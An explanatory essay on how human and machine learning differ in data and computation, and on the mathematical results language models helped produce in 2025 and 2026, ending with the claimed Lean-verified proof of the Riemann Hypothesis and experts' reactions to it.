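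These figures also suggest that people do much more computation per word than Llama 3 did. By the age of 12, a brain has done about 4 × 10^15 operations per word the child has encountered, while Llama 3 used about 2.4 × 10^12 per token. Most of the child's computation goes into seeing, moving and everything else a brain does, so only part of this difference can help with language. Still, some of the human advantage in sample efficiency may come from doing more computation on each piece of experience. Gul and colleagues chose not to limit computation in the BabyLM Challenge, partly because some estimates suggest that the entries use no more computation than a child's brain.

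The brain, however, uses very little energy. It runs on about 20 watts, so ARC Prize calculates that a participant used 0.6 cents' worth of electricity in a 90-minute session, trying about nine of its games. Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each. Those prices are for a whole set of games and don't cover energy alone, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain all of it.

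A newborn also benefits from its ancestors' experience. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) compares evolution to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, general set of data. A gazelle can run soon after birth because most of the learning has already happened through natural selection. On this view, training a network from scratch covers what both evolution and childhood provide in people, so comparing it with childhood alone is unfair.

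The comparison is limited because evolution has to pass on information through the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, and only part of that concerns the brain. By contrast, the largest Llama 3 model takes up about 800 gigabytes. Evolution could have given us useful inductive biases, since in a search like Levin's every well-chosen bit halves the work, but it can't have given us anything like a library of facts or a long list of procedures. Natural selection probably never favoured mathematics as such, so the biases that help mathematicians are likely to be general.

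### Methods shaped by limits

Griffiths argues that three limits explain much of what is distinctive about human thinking. People have little time, so they must learn from few examples. They each have one brain with fixed computing power, so they break problems into parts and reuse old solutions. And they can't copy what one brain has learned into another, so they need language, teaching and institutions to build on each other's knowledge.

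The Rubik's cube illustrates the second limit. Researchers have used computers to show that 20 moves are always enough to solve it, but the shortest solutions follow no pattern that a person could easily learn. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, with a method that fits in a short booklet. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of moves and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side.

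Griffiths sees no reason why a machine should share these human methods, since it can have more data, more processors and exact copies of what another machine has learned. He notes that Go experts found some AI moves alien because they could not see what immediate goal the moves served. In his account, intermediate goals help people cope with limited computation, and a machine with enough computation could plan all the way to the end.

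Finding a mathematical proof can take more computation than any machine will ever have. One correct lemma made the search for the 20-step proof quick, and research proofs are far longer. Lemmas are therefore useful to machines as well as people, although machines can try many more of them.

Data can also be scarce for machines. Griffiths expects them to resemble human learners more closely when they have little data to learn from, as in cosmology, where nobody can simply collect more observations. A mathematician who starts a new subject faces a similar shortage, because it has no proofs yet. A machine could produce some proofs of its own, as AlphaProof did with its millions of variants, but only if it could check them.

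## What machines proved in 2025 and 2026, and how

According to Vatter, two of the language models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 tied for 27th place with 46 students. Sixteen months later, a mathematician working with a language model released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

Olympiad problems have known answers, so solving them doesn't show that a model can do research. But the result persuaded some mathematicians to try models they had dismissed as too error-prone, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that they were soon using them to prove new theorems. Many started with the open questions left behind by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett,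 2026) explains that the first problems solved were minor. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) recalls that people could laugh off many of these solutions because the model had only found an answer already in the literature. This table lists results that were harder to dismiss.

| Date | Result | System and resources | Human share | Checking | Was the method new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
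| April 2026 | A bound on sets in which no number divides another | GPT-5.4 Pro | Developed the idea into a method | Lean | A new approach to the problem |
| May 2026 | Sets of small numbers with every possible number of sums | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, two hours | Wrote the proof that the model improved | The student who wrote that proof | One original idea in an existing framework |
| May 2026 | Erdős's unit distance conjecture is false | An OpenAI model | Posed the problem | Mathematicians accept it | It used a known link between two fields |
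| July 2026 | The Jacobian conjecture is false | Anthropic's Claude Fable | Posed the problem | A direct calculation | Unclear |
| August 2026 | Ten problems that had been stuck for a decade | An early GPT-6 Astra, under $2,000 each | Chose the problems | Lean | Experts often found precedents |
| September 2026 | A smooth fluid flow can break down under a smooth force | An unreleased OpenAI model, about 10,000 agents, 88 hours | Had come close with a similar approach | Lean, while experts struggle with the paper | Close to existing human work |
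| October 2026 | Several hundred results | An unreleased OpenAI model | Unclear | Lean for many of them | Varies |
| November 2026 | The Riemann Hypothesis and a generalisation | An internal version of Claude, six weeks | Set the direction and supplied part of the method | Lean and several independent checkers | Surprising links between known subjects |
| November 2026 | A stronger result on fluid flow | Two mathematicians with AI help | Unclear | None outside the team by 22 November | Unknown |

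### A thesis chapter in two hours

Gowers tried ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on questions from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. The questions concern how many different totals you can get by adding two members of a set, or one member to itself. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} gives seven totals, from 0 to 6. The set {0, 1, 3, 7} gives ten, the most that four numbers can give. Nathanson had shown that sets of k numbers below 2^k can produce every possible count of totals, and he asked whether smaller numbers would be enough.

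After 17 minutes, the model produced a construction in which the largest number grows only as fast as k². For k = 20, this lowers the limit from about a million to a modest multiple of 400. Gowers thinks that Nathanson's proof in effect used the powers of 2, and that the model replaced them with a well-known type of set that serves the same purpose with smaller numbers. The replacement is obvious once you notice the powers of 2, but the way Nathanson wrote his argument hid them. Gowers couldn't tell whether the model had noticed them in the same way.

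The next question was about adding any fixed number of a set's members. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had found how many different totals are possible for large sets. He used series such as 1, 4, 16, 64, in which each number is four times the one before. These series let him control how many sums coincide, such as 16 + 16 + 16 + 16 = 64 + 0 + 0 + 0, and each coincidence slightly reduces the number of different totals, but the numbers in the series grow exponentially.

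The model's first improvement was routine. For its second, it replaced the long series with separate pairs, u and 4u, using values of u that produce almost no other coincidences. Each pair still supplies the coincidence Rajagopal needed. There are only half as many of these coincidences, but the numbers can now be far smaller, growing as a fixed power of k. Rajagopal had not known whether such sets existed. He called the idea "completely original" as far as he could tell, and said he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. The ingredients date from 1938 and 1963, and the rest of the proof closely follows Rajagopal's.

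The model spent just under two hours on this question, including the write-ups. Gowers says he contributed no mathematics and rates the result as a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis in combinatorics. The timings don't show how many ideas the model rejected. Such counts are rare, but one exists from February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 needed 31 explorations to find a construction that the computer scientist Donald Knuth then wrote up with a proof.

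In April, GPT-5.4 Pro had supplied the idea for solving an Erdős problem about primitive sets, which are sets, such as the primes, in which no number divides another. The problem was to prove that if every member of such a set is large, the sum of 1/(a log a) over its members a can't be much more than 1. The usual approach, which Erdős began in the 1930s, estimates the chance that a random whole number belongs to certain families of multiples. The model's idea led instead to a random walk that divides by a prime power at each step. From 12, for example, the walk can divide by 2, 3 or 4, which takes it to 6, 4 or 3 with probabilities of 28, 44 and 28 per cent. Every number it visits divides the previous one, so it can visit at most one member of a primitive set, and its probabilities of visiting the members add up to at most 1. From a suitable distant starting point, the probability of visiting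 a large number a is close to 1/(a log a), so the sum of 1/(a log a) can't be much more than 1.

The argument is short once somebody has thought of the walk, and mathematicians have made it into a reusable method. People had missed the idea for decades, although all its parts were familiar.

### A run of counterexamples

On 20 May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first somewhat famous problem that a language model resolved. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a suitable grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, so that for large n the count always stays below n^1.01, n^1.001 and every other power of n with a fixed exponent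 above 1. The model found arrangements that exceed one of these powers.

In July, Claude Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns formulas that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. If a certain test from calculus gives the same non-zero number everywhere, such a formula is reversible close to every point. The conjecture said that a single formula of the same kind then reverses it everywhere. A counterexample is much harder to find than to check, because checking only requires applying the test and confirming that two inputs give the same output. The Algorithmic Bridge, another newsletter, quotes an assessment that it was "highly unlikely" that brute force had located this one. In the last days of July, people used social media to announce counterexamples to two more conjectures, one of them 153 years old.

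OpenAI released its ten results on 1 August and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each, at the prices of an existing model. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, points out that the company didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. If there had been 990 such failures, the cost would have been about $200,000 per solution.

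Two of the ten results attracted the most attention. In one, the model constructed the first group that isn't sofic. A group is sofic if rearrangements of finitely many objects can approximate it as closely as you like. The other result is about colouring. Suppose you draw a line in one of k colours between every two guests at a party. With enough guests, some three must be joined by lines of a single colour. For two colours, six guests are enough. The model proved that the number of guests needed grows faster than any exponential function of k. Gowers had once worked on this problem and had not necessarily expected to see it solved in his lifetime.

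### Why so many examples?

These four results are all examples or counterexamples, and on 12 August Gowers asked why. He first showed how hard it is to define a counterexample. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every large enough odd number is the sum of three primes. In logical form, this says that there is a number beyond which every odd number is such a sum, but nobody would call that number an example of anything. In 1981 Efim Gluskin proved a statement of almost the same form, that in every dimension there are two geometries about as different from each other as possible. He clearly did find examples, by choosing shapes at random. So the logical form of a statement doesn't determine what finding a proof is like.

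An example is a counterexample only if people had good reason to believe the opposite. Gowers doubts that many experts firmly believed every group to be sofic, and his own work on the colouring problem had aimed in the direction that turned out to be right. Mathematicians also look for examples constantly while proving general theorems, since a useful lemma is itself something whose existence they have to discover. He therefore doubts that models have a special affinity for examples. He suggests that they know a lot of mathematics and work fast enough to afford many failures, and that some ways of finding examples happen to reward this. He lists eight:

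1. Try standard examples one after another.
2. Build something from standard examples by standard methods, such as taking products.
3. Leave the object unspecified, start proving that it works, and let the proof reveal what it has to be like.
4. Try to prove that no example exists, and learn from the point where the proof fails.
5. Make a guess, diagnose what is wrong with it, and make a better one.
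6. Build the object in stages, meeting one requirement at each stage.
7. Choose an object at random and show that it probably works.
8. Show that nearly every object of a certain kind works.

Gowers expects models to be good at trying standard examples, building in stages, choosing at random and showing that nearly everything works. Leaving the object unspecified, trying to prove the opposite and improving a guess all require a sense of whether the current approach is making progress. He calls this sense a "nose", and it lets people abandon most of a search tree. He has the impression that models don't quite have it yet. When he discusses open problems with ChatGPT 5.6 Pro, it often reports that it has reduced his question to a narrower one. This sounds promising at first, but less so after five such reductions without progress.

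Experts' reactions fit this account. Experts are often amazed at first, then find on closer inspection that the approach was not very novel and that a suitable specialist could have come up with it given a small hint. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticises reports that portrayed Gowers as a sceptic. He had called the results extraordinarily impressive, said that models can also prove difficult theorems, and predicted that they would keep improving quickly.

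Gowers gives two reasons why training may not produce a nose. Published proofs leave out the failed attempts, so a model trained on them gets few examples of people abandoning bad ideas. And when a system has enough compute for a large search, training gives it little incentive to prune that search. The first reason applies mainly to learning from text. Gowers says that human mathematicians pick up the skill largely by doing mathematics. Reinforcement learning is also a form of practice, and through it AlphaProof learned to estimate how much work remains in a proof, which is a simple kind of nose. The second reason is more serious, though developers could remove it by changing the reward. Gowers suggests penalising a model for exploring too many dead ends or for lifting an answer from the literature.

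It is hard to test whether a model has this sense, because an idea that looks like the result of deep thought may come from an old paper. Gowers proposes giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have seen less of the literature, and examining which problems they solve. He would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which greatly improved on the earlier bounds and used a method unlike anything he had thought of trying. Much work followed as people learned what else the method could do.

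### Breaking a fluid

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down in finite time, for example by becoming infinitely fast at some point. On 8 September, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that it can, with a paper and a Lean proof. The result was another example in Gowers's terms, a flow with a smooth outside force acting on it, which the official statement of the problem allows.

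Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were also working on the problem. They were building on research into such breakdowns that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started, as Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) explains. After almost a year of work with heavy use of AI, they had a breakthrough on 15 August. They released their results, also with Lean proofs, on the day of OpenAI's announcement.

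Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes accounts from OpenAI and Buckmaster. OpenAI says it heard rumours on 1 September that two Millennium problems had been solved, and launched agents on all the open ones. The agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof about 88 hours later, and another model took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Buckmaster says OpenAI's approach was similar to his. He asked whether the model had trained on the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI told him the model didn't look up user data, but he says he got no answer about training. He also alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author, which Bubeck called "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

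This history makes the proof weaker evidence about what machines can do alone. A rumour that a problem has been solved is valuable because it gives other solvers a reason not to give up. The mathematician Martin Hairer says everyone agreed this would be the next Millennium problem to be solved. The search was also large. If about 10,000 agents all ran for the full 88 hours, they worked for a combined 100 years.

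Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but have found its 166 pages hard to learn from, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano, who uses AI in his own research, thinks the proof could help the field after serious rewriting. So by the end of September, the result had not met Gowers's standard. It settled a famous question, but its approach was close to one that people were already using, and it offered no new technique for others to take up.

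On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed a stronger Navier–Stokes result. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### Several hundred results at once

In early October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts of results from an unreleased model. Understanding AI counts 706 significant results, while Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* counts 377. One result can fill several manuscripts, which may explain much of the difference. Many of the results came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

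One of them is a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. OpenAI's paper is 49 pages long. A few weeks later, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page. If he is right, a result that number theorists had wanted for generations has a very short proof, and a machine found it first. But there are far too many possible half-pages of text to try blindly, so the model must have been very good at picking out plausible arguments.

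This was also a general theorem and not an example, so it weakened the pattern that Gowers had noticed two months earlier.

### The Riemann Hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes in a complex number, which you can picture as a point on a map, and returns another. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the points where it returns zero determine how far the count of prime numbers differs from its usual estimate. Some of these zeros lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that all the others lie on one vertical line, where the first coordinate is a half. Computers had confirmed this for trillions of zeros, but there are infinitely many.

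In Claude's first known attempt, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic asked it in late July to solve the problem, and it tried more than 600 approaches without success, according to Live Science's *This is what happened with Claude and me*. But it made a large advance on a related problem, and Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine then proved that result more intuitively and extended it. The papers listed in *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) suggest that this advance was the theorem that more than two thirds of the zeros lie on the line. The earlier record in that list was two fifths.

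Alpöge worked on the full problem with an internal version of Claude from 6 October to 16 November. He started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov put an upper limit on the number of points of a certain kind by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each of them. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, counting repetitions, so if its degree is 1,000 and it has a tenfold zero at every point, there are at most 100 points. Showing that a zero is tenfold takes calculus, which has no direct equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be.

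The human contribution is hard to determine. MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) reports reconstructions in which the chain itself was Claude's idea. Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out and that his description of them might make no sense. He clearly set the direction, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

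Comparing this attempt with the July one can't separate the contribution of human guidance from Claude's. A good human sense of direction may have helped more than 600 lines of attack, but Claude may also have improved in the meantime, and Alpöge could build on what he had learned from the summer's work.

### Is the proof right?

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code but no readable paper. He had generated a version in ordinary language, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. On 21 November, the organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. They checked the most likely points of failure and found that all 175,187 files compile, that the final theorem is the Riemann Hypothesis as Mathlib defines it, and that the proof makes no extra assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves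 the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

A bug in Lean could in principle let a false proof through, but programmers have written versions of its kernel in several languages, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. While others were still checking the proof, Maynard put the chance that it was correct at 98 or 99 per cent. No one has reported a serious error. The Clay Institute won't consider awarding its prize until at least two years after an eligible publication, but that rule is about general acceptance.

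Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil made public a rival proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome. Masullo had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI, and his draft of about 900 pages takes a completely different approach. He said it wasn't ready to submit. Brian Conrad, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, found it credible and without major gaps, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Vakil later reported that several people had used AI to find possible problems in it, according to TechRadar's *Claude may have cracked a $1 million math problem*. The draft remains unconfirmed, but if Masullo can repair it, people will have proved the same theorem without AI.

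### What the proof's ideas look like

In March 2026, Terence Tao said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a solution will need a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. As recently as October, he had guessed that people and AI together might find a proof by 2050.

Early accounts suggest that the proof is closer to a new connection than to a new type of mathematics. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic and his colleagues used Claude to cut the proof's code from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Rubinstein then explained the main argument in 15 steps, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. The argument connects prime numbers with elliptic curves and theta functions in a surprising way. One central idea is to construct highly divisible objects that can't be very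 large. These properties are hard to combine, because a positive whole number divisible by 1,000 must be at least 1,000. Stepanov's argument is similar, with repeated zeros in place of divisibility and degree in place of size.

None of these subjects is new. Riemann used a theta function in his 1859 paper. The new part seems to be making Stepanov's method work for whole numbers, which is a large achievement but extends a known idea. So the proof doesn't obviously contain the new category of object that would decide Gangloff's bet against search.

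On 2 December, Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note, written with help from ChatGPT, that explains one part of the argument. According to MeteoWeb, she defines a weighted sum over primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81 and so on). She multiplies the value at j⁴ by 4j³, roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so that the samples approximate an average over all numbers. Holtz proves that the hypothesis is true if this average always stays below a certain limit, because a single zero off the line would make the sum swing high enough to exceed it. She leaves the hardest part, proving that the average does stay below the limit, to the Lean code.

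Experts disagree about how much they have learned so far. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it at all, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal called what Alpöge released garbled. Maynard thinks the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people understand it properly. Most of these reactions came in the first days, before the shorter versions appeared, so they are better evidence about the original code than about the ideas in it.

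Tao worries about losing the knowledge that surrounds a proof, which he calls the "penumbra." The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him as comparing the work to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. Someone who spends years on a problem learns why the obvious approaches fail and which steps are essential. Some of that gets into the paper, but none of it gets into a Lean file. Tao also noted that this time there is at least a human author to ask.

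### Does it pass Gowers's test?

The Riemann proof easily meets part of Gowers's standard. It went far beyond everything known before, since the best earlier results placed about two thirds of the zeros on the line. It also covers every zero, so the most famous machine result is now a general theorem rather than an example or a counterexample.

Follow-up work has also begun. Besides the shorter versions, two expositions of more than 1,000 pages appeared within about ten days, though AI did much of the writing and nobody has fully reviewed them. On 29 November, a group called Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions, which would show that the method is reusable if the extension is correct. Its Lean proof compiles but takes three outside theorems as assumptions, and someone still has to check that it states them correctly.

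It is less clear whether the method is as surprising as the one for cap sets. Gowers wanted a model to come up with a technique unlike anything he had thought of trying. Alpöge started with the idea of adapting Stepanov's proof, so a person chose the most important branch of the search tree. Claude then went down that branch further and faster than he could follow. That takes great skill, but Gowers thought models might lack a different skill, knowing which branch to choose.

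Gowers said that the best human proofs are surprising at first but seem natural with hindsight. The argument for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis may turn out to be the better candidate for such a proof, since an expert condensed it from 49 pages to half a page within weeks.
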